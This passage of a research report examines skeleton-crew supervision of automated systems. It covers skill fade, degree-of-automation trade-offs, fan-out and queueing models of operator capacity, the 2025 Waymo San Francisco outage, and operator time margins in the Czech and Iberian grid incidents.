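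### Skills and knowledge that fade

Bainbridge separates manual control skills from knowledge of how the plant behaves, but both need use. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they acquire it properly only by acting on the plant and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Grid companies that are losing experienced staff now face that problem.

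Evidence from working professionals is scarce. The best-known recent example is a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible polyps during colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI before and after its introduction. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

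This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. The doctors may also have got used to waiting for the AI's marker and searched less actively, rather than losing a skill in Bainbridge's sense. That habit could disappear quickly once the AI was gone, so the distinction matters for training even though the result for the patient is the same.

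The finding is relevant to control rooms because it concerns experienced professionals in their normal work, and the change appeared within months. It fits tasks like scanning camera pictures or trends for something slightly wrong better than it fits manual takeover. The Polish doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout, while an operator may go a year without doing the job the software has taken over, so an operator's loss could be larger. Simulator training might offset it. Morrow and Hughes Green name skill retention as a challenge for operators who rarely perform critical actions by hand, but they give no figures, and there appears to be no comparable measurement from a working control room.

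### The disputed trade-off

An operator who still has every skill may take over badly if they don't know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task and a computer adviser that later failed. They compared five arrangements, listed in MITRE's *Automation in Aviation*: the person worked alone, received suggestions, approved the system's decisions, could only veto them, or, under full automation, did nothing. After the failure, people who had been less involved understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. Intermediate arrangements did less harm than full automation. People don't forget how to navigate in one session, so they had lost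 situation awareness, meaning an up-to-date understanding of what is going on, rather than skill. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a laboratory study of simulated flight, similarly found that pilots who kept the final decision to fire responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general version of this result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Under the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, a higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve routine work but make recovery worse when the automation fails. Their 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They calculated a rank correlation for each experiment, where +1 means that performance consistently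 improved as automation increased and −1 that it consistently got worse. The average was +0.51 for routine work, −0.34 for recovery and −0.29 for situation awareness, although only about half of the experiments measured recovery.

The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Grid software that calculates which lines would overload only analyses information, so it is safer than software that proposes a remedy, which counts as choosing an action even if the operator must approve it.

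Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have studied automation in nuclear control rooms for many years, do not believe the effect extends to such work. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. More automation improved routine work in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. Three measured situation awareness and found no effect on it. Only one measured recovery, and it also found no effect.

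Jamieson and Skraaning then published an experiment of their own, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They put licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant and its control room. The crews followed operating procedures on a computer, with four degrees of automation from fully manual upwards. The scenario, which Skraaning and Jamieson later described in detail, opened with a half-hour test of 16 pilot valves in the pressure relief system, during which one relief valve stuck open. A disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief system into use again, so the crew had to deal with the same stuck valve under pressure. The right response was to close a separate block valve quickly, before the reactor lost too much coolant.

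With more automation, the crews had better situation awareness and were no slower or less effective. Their workload did not change. These results agreed with earlier work in the same research programme, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had reanalysed in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated reactor from cold start-up to half power. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track, had experts examine 17 probable cases, and concluded that the degradation they had expected was absent. In a 2002 experiment on a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming the response to failures. However, most of the participants were engineers, and they worked alone.

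Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the 2020 paper. The most serious is that the relief valve failed but the procedure software worked throughout, so the software could well have helped operators manage the fault. The study also had no measure of routine work, and with eight crews it might have missed a real effect. Situation awareness was measured by asking operators afterwards which plant readings had been important, which tests whether they knew that a valve's position mattered, not whether they knew the valve was open. Finally, the operators reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased, as the lumberjack model predicts.

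Skraaning and Jamieson responded to the criticism about the amount of data by adding two more scenarios. This gave them a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, and they still found no effect on response time or performance. They also defended the measure of situation awareness, for which plant experts had decided in advance which readings mattered. They suggested that the operators may have complained because they were unfamiliar with the new procedures or disliked them. That is possible, but a company planning to reduce a crew should take such complaints seriously.

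Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, gives the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example of automation that worked as designed but received unreliable data. Faults in the surrounding equipment are a real danger, and the experiment is good evidence that professionals using highly automated procedures can handle at least one such fault. It is much weaker evidence of how a grid operator would cope with an AI that recommends the wrong switching action, because nobody in the simulator had to realise that the procedure software was giving bad advice.

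### Why laboratories and simulators disagree

The people are an obvious difference. A student who learned the task that morning knows little about it beyond what the automation shows. A licensed operator understands the plant and can consult colleagues and check other displays. When the automation does more of the routine work, the operator may use the spare time to look around, which would explain why situation awareness went up in the simulator.

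Automation failures also occur differently in experiments than in real work. Skraaning and Jamieson quote the psychologist Shayne Loft, who admits that experiments, including his own, usually give participants a fixed number of random failures. In real work, failures depend on conditions, and operators learn to expect them in some situations. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate how well professionals perform. Research on automated driving is similarly biased towards simple failures. A review that Skraaning and Jamieson discuss found only two studies in which the failure came from interacting parts of the system.

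Simulator studies are biased in the other direction, because crews know that researchers are watching and that something will probably go wrong. The stuck valve recurred in every version of the scenario, so crews had a chance to learn the answer, though many did not find it or apply it consistently. A scenario is also much shorter than a year of uneventful shifts. The experiments on both sides therefore measure what happens when people lose track of a situation over minutes or hours, and none tested what happens to skill over years.

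For these reasons, the meta-analysis average is a poor predictor of how a professional crew will perform, but the simulator results do not justify leaving the crew with nothing to do. Skraaning's newer experiments in Halden, Norway, should be more informative because they are closer to what someone on a skeleton crew would face. They test operators individually on a simulated small reactor in which automatic systems hide faults or work against each other.

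### Remedies for a shift of two

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Some would welcome this, since at one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching to manual. A grid crew cannot turn off its protective relays for practice, but one operator could work out a solution to an overload before looking at the software's suggestion, then compare the two. This takes perhaps ten minutes on a quiet shift. It exercises the operator's knowledge of the network and shows where the software tends to go wrong, but doesn't provide practice in the fast, coordinated work of a real emergency.

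That requires a simulator. A primitive one is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, according to Bainbridge, but quick and accurate reactions need one that closely resembles the plant. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has imagined, so crews should practise general ways of finding out what is wrong as well as set responses. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Upgrade and Modernization of Nuclear Power Plant Training Simulators* (2006) repeat the international requirement for continuing simulator training for control-room shift teams, covering accidents as well as normal running. Nuclear Engineering International reports that full-scope simulators can be fully booked for months. It reports elsewhere that efforts to improve operators' grasp of the fundamentals reduced the number of serious events only for a short time, because companies did not build the lessons into their standards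 and later training.

Two people on shift cannot leave for a day in a simulator, so the company needs enough other operators to replace them. Valemon had 14 operators for two posts. Covering two posts round the clock takes 336 hours a week, or 24 hours per operator before allowing for holidays and sickness, which should leave time for drills. With only eight operators, each would have to work 42 hours a week to cover the posts, before any training.

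One remedy for complacency is to plant errors among the software's recommendations. If an operator approves 20 recommendations per shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong one appears about once in 50 shifts. Adding one deliberate error to each shift gives the operator a reason to keep looking. But about 50 of every 51 errors are then fakes, and an operator who spots a real one may take it for an exercise. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. The software would at least have to reveal each fake as soon as the operator responded, and prevent approved fakes from reaching the equipment. Conklin and colleagues instead propose requiring the operator to regularly review a sample of real decisions that the AI would otherwise have handled alone. Nobody has tested their scheme yet, but it puts no false information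 on the screen.

Rotation helps operators stay attentive. In Mackworth's experiments, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. Two operators could similarly take turns watching the cameras or the AI's queue, with the other handling phone calls and permits instead of resting. This would work on quiet nights, but not when a fault needs both of them or when one is ill and the company runs the shift with a single operator.

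Adaptive task allocation shifts work between the operator and the AI as the operator's load changes. In the submarine proposal, the operator reviews more of the AI's reasoning when things are calm, partly to preserve skill, and the AI handles more by itself when the boat is busy. Software would estimate the load from the boat's depth, nearby traffic and manoeuvres, without attaching sensors to the crew. But busy periods are often abnormal, and the AI may also be least reliable then. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that handing over more work under load can train people to approve without thinking, and their design records every decision the AI handles alone so that it can be reviewed later.

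A control room could adopt only the part of this scheme that applies in quiet periods, when the software would hand routine decisions back to the operators. They would get practice on real equipment, with time to correct a mistake. During an upset, a crew of two would still need automation to hold the process steady or shut it down, because they would have to work out what the plant was doing before they could safely run it themselves.

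## How many sites one operator can supervise

The crews described so far have mostly looked after one plant or network. Companies save far more when the same crew looks after many sites, as satellite companies already do and as the American reactor designer NuScale plans to do with several reactors in one control room. A company can partly calculate how many sites a crew can supervise, but the number also depends on whether the sites have trouble one at a time, as people usually assume in the calculation.

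### Fan-out

Suppose a site runs by itself for a while, asks for help, occupies an operator until the problem is solved, and then runs by itself again. If it asks every 100 minutes and each request takes 5, it uses 5 per cent of one operator's time, so 20 such sites would use all of it. The general formula is

fan-out = time between a site's requests ÷ time each request takes.

The idea of fan-out comes from robotics. Olsen and Goodrich proposed it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* as a way to judge how much of a person's attention a robot needs, and Olsen and Wood tested it on simulated search robots in *Fan-out*. A car has a fan-out of about one because it makes progress only while somebody steers it. A factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for months has a very high fan-out. Fan-out depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine, since a robot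 in a wood with half as many trees can go longer without help.

These times were hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first placed a robot at a random spot, gave it a goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. This method consistently overestimated how long people would leave the robot alone. Users redirected it early when they saw trouble coming, or gave it short errands because they didn't trust it with long ones. A company that estimates fan-out from how long its sites can run unaided would probably make the same mistake.

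The time each request takes also grows with the number of sites. Olsen and Wood divide this time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving the problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when more robots are on the screen, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ. A fan-out calculated from an operator with five sites is therefore too high for an operator with fifty.

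### Adding the waits

The simple formula assumes that the operator turns to each site the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator has not noticed the problem. Their version is

fan-out = time running unaided ÷ (time each request takes + waiting time) + 1.

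With no waiting, this gives the same answer as before. A site that needs 6 minutes of help every 8 hours has a fan-out of 80. If each problem also goes unnoticed for 6 minutes on average, the fan-out drops to about 40.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits by having 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers, supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Helping a drone took about 82 seconds on average. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that they needed help. Including these waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how the software helped with planning. The reduction was smallest in veto mode, where the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version of the software showed upcoming busy periods and suggested how to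 avoid them, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones.

Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The formula is also limited as a prediction, because its waiting times came from people handling four drones and would change with eight. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as an upper limit. Operators in the study lost much more time to problems they had missed than to queues, but the queueing calculations below leave out missed problems.

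Cummings and Mitchell also assumed that people can solve only one complex problem at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to help automated cars past road works, found that remote operators could handle several requests in parallel, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. These operators were fresh and alert, which someone ten hours into a night shift probably wouldn't be.

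### Forty sites, one or two operators

Suppose a company has sites like the one above, each sending a request every 8 hours that takes 6 minutes to handle, on average. One operator could in theory supervise 80 of them, but the requests would fill every minute of the shift, and the operator would keep up only if each arrived just as the previous one was finished. Real requests come in clumps, and the operator can't use the gaps between them to handle later requests. The backlog therefore never quite clears, and in the standard queueing model it grows without limit. In reality, a site that is already waiting can't send another request, which keeps the queue finite. Even so, the operator would be busy 92 per cent of the time and the average wait would be about 38 minutes.

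With 40 sites, a request arrives every 12 minutes on average and the operator is busy half the time. This share is the utilisation, *u*. If requests arrive at random and the time each takes follows an exponential distribution, meaning many short jobs and a few long ones, then

average wait = time each request takes × *u* / (1 − *u*).

At 50 per cent utilisation, when the operator is free for half the shift, the average wait is 6 minutes and about 22 per cent of requests wait longer than 10 minutes. Allowing for sites that are already waiting would reduce the average by less than a minute.

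A second operator makes a large difference. Call centres work out the chance that a caller has to wait with a formula called Erlang C, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, describes for teams of remote drivers. If *A* is the average number of operators that the requests keep busy and *N* is the number on shift, the formula is

chance of waiting = *X* / (*S* + *X*), where *X* = (*A*ᴺ / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *A*)

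and *S* is the sum of *A*ᵏ / *k*! for *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. For 40 sites *A* is 0.5, and with two operators *X* is 0.167 and *S* is 1.5, so one request in ten has to wait. The average wait falls from 6 minutes to 0.4, and fewer than 1 per cent of requests wait more than 10 minutes.

Sharing sites between operators shortens waits even when the company adds no staff. Callers wait 6 minutes on average when two operators each have their own 40 sites, but only 2 minutes when the operators share all 80, because neither sits idle while the other has a queue. However, both operators then have to know all 80 sites well enough to help, and the average time to handle a call might rise from 6 minutes to 8.

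One operator also cannot help one site and watch the others at the same time. For this reason, *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) separates the jobs of fleet manager, who looks for abnormalities across all the vehicles, and remote operator, who helps one vehicle at a time. A manager who takes over a vehicle becomes its remote operator, and then nobody is managing the fleet. With only one person on shift, this happens at every request for help.

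### The 70 per cent limit

Staffing studies often advise keeping operators below 70 per cent utilisation. In the best-known experiment behind this advice, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel in 2007 on a simulation of missiles in flight. Participants controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, redirecting them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance declined significantly above 70 per cent utilisation, and suggested that the figure might help predict staffing needs elsewhere.

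The figure has an older source. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, trace it to a 1978 queueing model of air traffic control by Schmidt, in which delays rose rapidly as controllers went from 65 to 75 per cent busy. The formula for the average wait shows why a model would give that result. For the sites in the example and one operator, it gives:

| Sites | Utilisation | Average wait | Requests waiting over 10 minutes |
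|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 6 minutes | 22% |
| 56 | 70% | 14 minutes | 42% |
| 64 | 80% | 24 minutes | 57% |
| 72 | 90% | 54 minutes | 76% |

The wait rises faster and faster as operators get busier, with no sudden change at 70 per cent. The point at which it becomes unacceptable depends on how much harm a late answer does. A company whose sites can safely wait an hour could keep its operators busier than one whose sites can wait only five minutes, for which even 50 per cent is too much.

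Lee and colleagues also looked for a threshold in people's errors. They gave 28 students a simplified air traffic task in which they had to choose a speed for each new aircraft that would keep it clear of the others. The chance of failing to prevent a collision rose steadily, from about 28 per cent at 33 per cent utilisation to about 36 per cent at 90 per cent utilisation, with no sudden jump. However, they measured utilisation from the start of each break, so it rose the longer a student had been working. The students may simply have performed worse the longer they went without a rest.

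Being busy 70 per cent of the time is a reasonable warning level for a busy control room, but a poor target for a skeleton crew. The figure comes from short simulations of demanding work, and it describes averages, which can hide peaks in workload. For example, a crew that is busy 20 per cent of the time over a month can still be overwhelmed for an hour.

### When many sites call at once

All the waits above depend on the assumption that problems at different sites arise independently. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state this assumption explicitly for their model of robot teams, and the drones in the 2008 experiment were also independent. The assumption is reasonable for worn bearings and stuck sensors, but sites that share weather, a power supply or a software version can all fail at once.

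If a storm causes 10 of the 40 sites to need attention at the same moment, and each still takes 6 minutes, a single operator reaches the last one after 54 minutes and two operators reach it after 24. On an ordinary day, sites wait an average of 0.4 minutes for the same two operators, so nobody could predict the storm delay from their record over the previous year. Each site would probably take longer than 6 minutes, because storm damage is harder to sort out than a routine fault and the operators will also have phone calls to answer.

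To reach all ten sites within 10 minutes, the company would need five operators. On an ordinary day they would be busy only 10 per cent of the time. That is expensive, and it may not be safe, because people are bad at watching for rare events. But a company that staffs for ordinary days will have too few operators in a storm.

Goodall's 2024 thought experiment about police lockdowns describes the same problem on a much larger scale. If automated vehicles did all the driving in the United States and each needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, the fan-out would be 4,764. Goodall had estimated that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment, and if an emergency left all of them needing a human driver, the country's entire remote workforce would be too small for that one city. A smaller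 version of this scenario happened in 2025.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in the city, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They wait for the answer, which normally takes seconds.

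Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that traffic signals began to fail at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to agents rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stayed where they were at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates how often a car was waiting for an agent.

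SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which must mean stops, because there were only 829 cars. According to its account of a city hearing in March 2026, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The event also overloaded a second small team, which answered Waymo's hotline for first responders. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency staff called the hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

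Waymo's staffing figures are from two months later. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each, close to the forty sites in the example. The agents share one pool, so in principle they could all have worked on San Francisco's cars, with about 12 cars per agent.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). If every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, 70 agents could have answered them all in 50 minutes. Average demand therefore probably did not exceed the whole team's capacity, unless answers took much longer than usual. Waymo attributes the backlog to a "concentrated spike" in requests. The agents also had to help cars in other cities, and Waymo assigns some requests only to agents with the right certification, so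 far fewer than 70 may have been available for a given request.

Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has relative to its fleet. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Without that rate, outsiders can't work out the companies' fan-out or tell whether a small crew is adequate or has just been lucky.

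Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The evidence mostly supports this. Each car did roughly what its designers intended when it stopped and asked. That is cautious behaviour for a single car, but several hundred cars followed the same rule in the same hour, and a car stopped in front of an ambulance is not in a safe state. Waymo says it set the rules for asking during its early deployment and needed to adapt them to its present scale.

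The requests also affected one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to free particular cars first. An agent who takes requests in order of arrival cannot do that. This is worse than the storm in the example, where the ten sites don't affect one another. A power grid has a similar problem, because one overloaded line can overload the next.

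Most of Waymo's remedies reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out so cars there need less confirmation, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. It used a similar approach when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m. Some cars still got stuck, and Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several caused traffic jams.

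Taking cars off the road before a storm is sensible, and an offshore platform can similarly shut down, but a grid company has to keep its substations running. It can only reduce how much help they need or have more people ready. Fleets are also growing. Waymo had 4,488 cars by the end of November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo expects its cars to need help less often per mile, which would justify more cars per agent on a normal day but would help little on a day when they all meet the same problem. Cummings, who with Mitchell had added waiting time to the fan-out formula, argued after the power cut that governments should regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

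### Staffing a seat around the clock

Adding a second operator around the clock means hiring five or six more people, because a week has 168 hours. At 40 hours each, 4.2 people could cover one seat if nobody took a holiday, fell ill or went on a course. *Impact of Launch Cadence on the Automation & Economics of Constellation Operations* (Pizzuto and Ziegler, 2024) uses a minimum of 5.4 full-time people for each seat in its estimates for satellite control teams. At that level, each person spends about 1,620 of their 2,080 contracted hours a year in the seat, which leaves about 57 eight-hour days for holidays, sickness and training.

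Breaks increase the number of staff needed. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, puts its remote specialists on 12-hour shifts, alternating four days on and three off with three on and four off. That averages 42 hours a week, so four people can cover one seat around the clock with no one in reserve. Aurora also tells them to leave their workstations entirely during breaks, which a lone operator can't do unless someone else takes over. Tesla's remote staff typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift in the seat and have an hour of breaks. With the same breaks, a control room with one person per shift would be empty for three hours a day.

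Keeping one operator on duty for the forty sites therefore takes at least 5.4 salaries, and keeping two takes at least 10.8. The second operator cuts the average wait by more than five minutes. Dealing with the storm in time would take five operators on duty, and so 27 people on the payroll, which most companies would hesitate to employ for a storm that comes twice a year. Valemon has 14 operators for two posts, or seven per post, comfortably above the minimum of 5.4.

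The usual compromise is to keep people on call. The satellite company Iridium moved its planning and orbit teams from round-the-clock shifts to office hours after it introduced automatic monitoring that could notify staff remotely. An on-call engineer costs much less than staffing a position around the clock, and may know more about the fault than the operator does. Waymo has over 100 specialists available at any hour for its most serious incidents, as well as incident managers who are always on duty.

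On-call staff arrive late, however, and much of the harm in a common-cause event may come early. Suppose an on-call colleague needs 30 minutes to wake up, log in and understand the situation. In the ten-site storm, a lone operator will have dealt with five sites by then, and the colleague's help cuts the time to reach the last site from 54 minutes to 42. Two operators already on shift would finish the last two sites just as the colleague was ready to start, so the colleague would make no difference.

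The 30 minutes also start only when somebody calls for help, and a busy operator may put that off in the hope of catching up. An automatic rule works better, such as calling for help whenever three sites are waiting. If the trigger is too low, it would wake people unnecessarily, as alarms do on ships with unattended engine rooms, and tired engineers are slower the next time. The company should also check where its on-call staff live, because a storm that disables ten sites may also cut off their homes' power and internet.

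## Whether an operator has time to intervene

An operator's time margin is the time before harm becomes unavoidable minus the time the operator needs to notice, decide and act. If the margin is negative, even an excellent operator can't prevent the harm. An on-call engineer who needs 30 minutes to log in and understand a fault is quick enough for some grid emergencies and far too late for others. An operator already in the control room can also be too late for some.

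### Working out the margin

The operator has to notice the alarm, turn to it from other work, find out what is wrong, choose a remedy, send the command and wait for the equipment to respond. When a power line is overloaded, for example, a power station may need several minutes to change its output, and the line stays overloaded until it does.

Suppose a line can safely run overloaded for 15 minutes. An operator with nothing else to do notices after half a minute, takes 4 minutes to diagnose the cause and 2 to choose a remedy, and spends half a minute sending the command. The power stations then take 5 minutes to respond. The total is 12 minutes, which leaves a margin of 3. If the operator is first busy with another site for 6 minutes, which was the average wait for the lone operator of forty sites, the total is 18 minutes and the response comes 3 minutes too late.

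Operators can usually answer a simple alarm in under a minute, but diagnosing an unfamiliar fault takes much longer. The best-known figures come from a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US nuclear regulator in 1983. It estimates how often a control-room crew would still not have diagnosed an abnormal event after a given time:

| Time available | Chance of no correct diagnosis |
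|---|---|
| 1 minute | certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |

Swain and Guttmann based these numbers on expert judgement, not measurements, and assumed a full crew. A lone operator would probably be slower. The chemical industry uses a similar figure. In its 2001 guide to layer of protection analysis, a method of estimating risk, the Center for Chemical Process Safety assumes that an operator with ten minutes, a clear signal and a simple, well-documented task fails one time in ten. German nuclear rules are stricter and require automatic systems to handle the first 30 minutes of the accidents a plant is designed for.

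In the example, noticing the problem, sending the command and waiting for the power stations to respond take 6 of the 15 minutes, which leaves 9 for diagnosis and decision. An average operator needs 6 minutes for those two steps. But going by the nuclear figures, more than one crew in ten would need longer than 9. A margin calculated from average times can therefore be positive even when the chance of failure is considerable.

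### How fast grid events move

Operators need time to approve or veto an action. Where they have none, people can still set advance limits, which are rules for what the automation may do and under what conditions.

| Event | Time before harm | Suitable role for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit, frequency collapse | Under a second to several seconds | Advance limits only |
| Voltage instability | Seconds to minutes | Approval of early preventive steps, advance limits after that |
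| Thermal overload | Minutes, longer if slight | Approval of a prepared remedy, or veto if the operator may be busy |
| Shortage of generation | Hours | Approval |

When generation is short, requiring an operator's approval adds little delay, because power stations take much longer to start than the operator takes to decide. On the day of the Iberian blackout, one gas-fired station needed an hour and a half to start and another needed at least two hours, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Ten minutes spent deciding would barely have delayed them. But the operator has to give the order while the shortage is still only a forecast.

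The time an operator has to respond to an overload varies widely. Czech grid rules allowed one transformer to run at 120 per cent of its limit for up to three hours, but an operator switched off a line in the same area after less than nine minutes at 143 per cent.

### Eight minutes in the Czech Republic

On 4 July 2025, a cable broke on a line carrying about 1,200 megawatts. The ICS Investigation Expert Panel's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025) times the events to the second. The what-if software had calculated that losing this line would load a smaller one, V208, to 98.2 per cent of its limit, so V208 needed no remedy if only the first line failed. But 38 seconds after the break, a power station boiler in the affected area also failed. The load on V208 soon rose to 126 per cent of its limit, then to 143 per cent.

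The dispatchers noticed the problem and started work immediately, but took much longer to diagnose it. The failed station's circuit breaker was still closed even though the station was producing nothing, and some smaller plants sent no live data to the control room. Just over seven minutes after the break, an operator phoned the station's owner and learned that its output was zero. Meanwhile, the dispatchers had looked for a way to reroute the power and found none that worked. They judged that changing other power stations' output would take too long.

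At 11:59:44 an operator switched off V208 to save it from permanent damage. Three seconds later a relay opened the second of the area's three connections to the rest of the grid, and the third opened within a tenth of a second. The area was about 1,800 megawatts short of power and collapsed in 780 milliseconds. The Czech grid lost about 28 per cent of its consumption.

*4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, attributes the growing overloads to the unexpected loss of generation. A check that removes one line or power station at a time doesn't cover two failures within a minute. The remedies that dispatchers normally try first needed more time than they had. A prepared scheme for disconnecting some of the area's customers might have relieved line V208 soon enough, with much less disruption than losing them all.

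### The Iberian blackout

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Operators had spent the previous half hour trying to steady the grid, but they had no time to act in the final stage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), which presents an expert panel's final report, describes the collapse as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity, some for 16 hours.

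Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Operators can lower it by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

Starting at 12:03, power flows and voltages swung back and forth for nearly five minutes, and at 12:19 a second, slower oscillation began. According to Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, its operators connected extra lines, cut exports to France and Portugal and fixed the flow on a direct-current link to France. They also disconnected shunt reactors, because the voltage dipped during the swings. The oscillations died down, but the lines were more lightly loaded and fewer reactors were absorbing reactive power. From 12:22 the voltage climbed. The operators began reconnecting reactors and asked for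 gas-fired power stations, which can regulate voltage continuously, but the first would not have been ready until 14:00.

Operators may have had a better chance to intervene earlier in the day. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. Operators switched one reactor six times in three hours. High voltage had already disconnected a customer at around 10:30, and EPRI criticises the operators for not moving to more cautious operation. According to pv magazine, they also lacked a live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied.

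Red Eléctrica considers nothing before noon significant, although it calls the disconnection of some railway transformers shortly after 11:00 a prelude to what came later. Both accounts come from parties with a stake in the findings. The electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's work, and Red Eléctrica blames generators for failing to control voltage as the rules required. But ENTSO-E also dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30. If operators had then ordered the gas power station that needed an hour and a half to start, it could have been running by noon. One station might not have been enough, and the need for it is much clearer in hindsight. Still, operators probably had their chance to change the outcome in the two hours before 12:32, rather than in the minute after it.

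At 12:32, large solar and wind plants began reducing their output by about 500 megawatts. Under Spanish rules they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so absorption also fell and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 more within the next two seconds. Each loss removed more absorption and raised the voltage for the remaining plants. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:24 it collapsed.

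The first and second losses were 19 seconds apart, about as long as a professional needed for one routine alarm in the pipeline experiment. Operators had little warning in the 57 seconds before the first loss. Gouverneur (2025) reports in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that the voltage on the main grid at the Granada transformer was 417.9 kilovolts, well below the Spanish limit of 435. About 42 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was still disconnected at 12:32, and ENTSO-E found that operators couldn't have connected it by hand in time.

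Automatic defences responded in time, but to the falling frequency rather than the high voltage. They disconnected customers, which reduced demand and pushed the voltage even higher.

### When demand disappears

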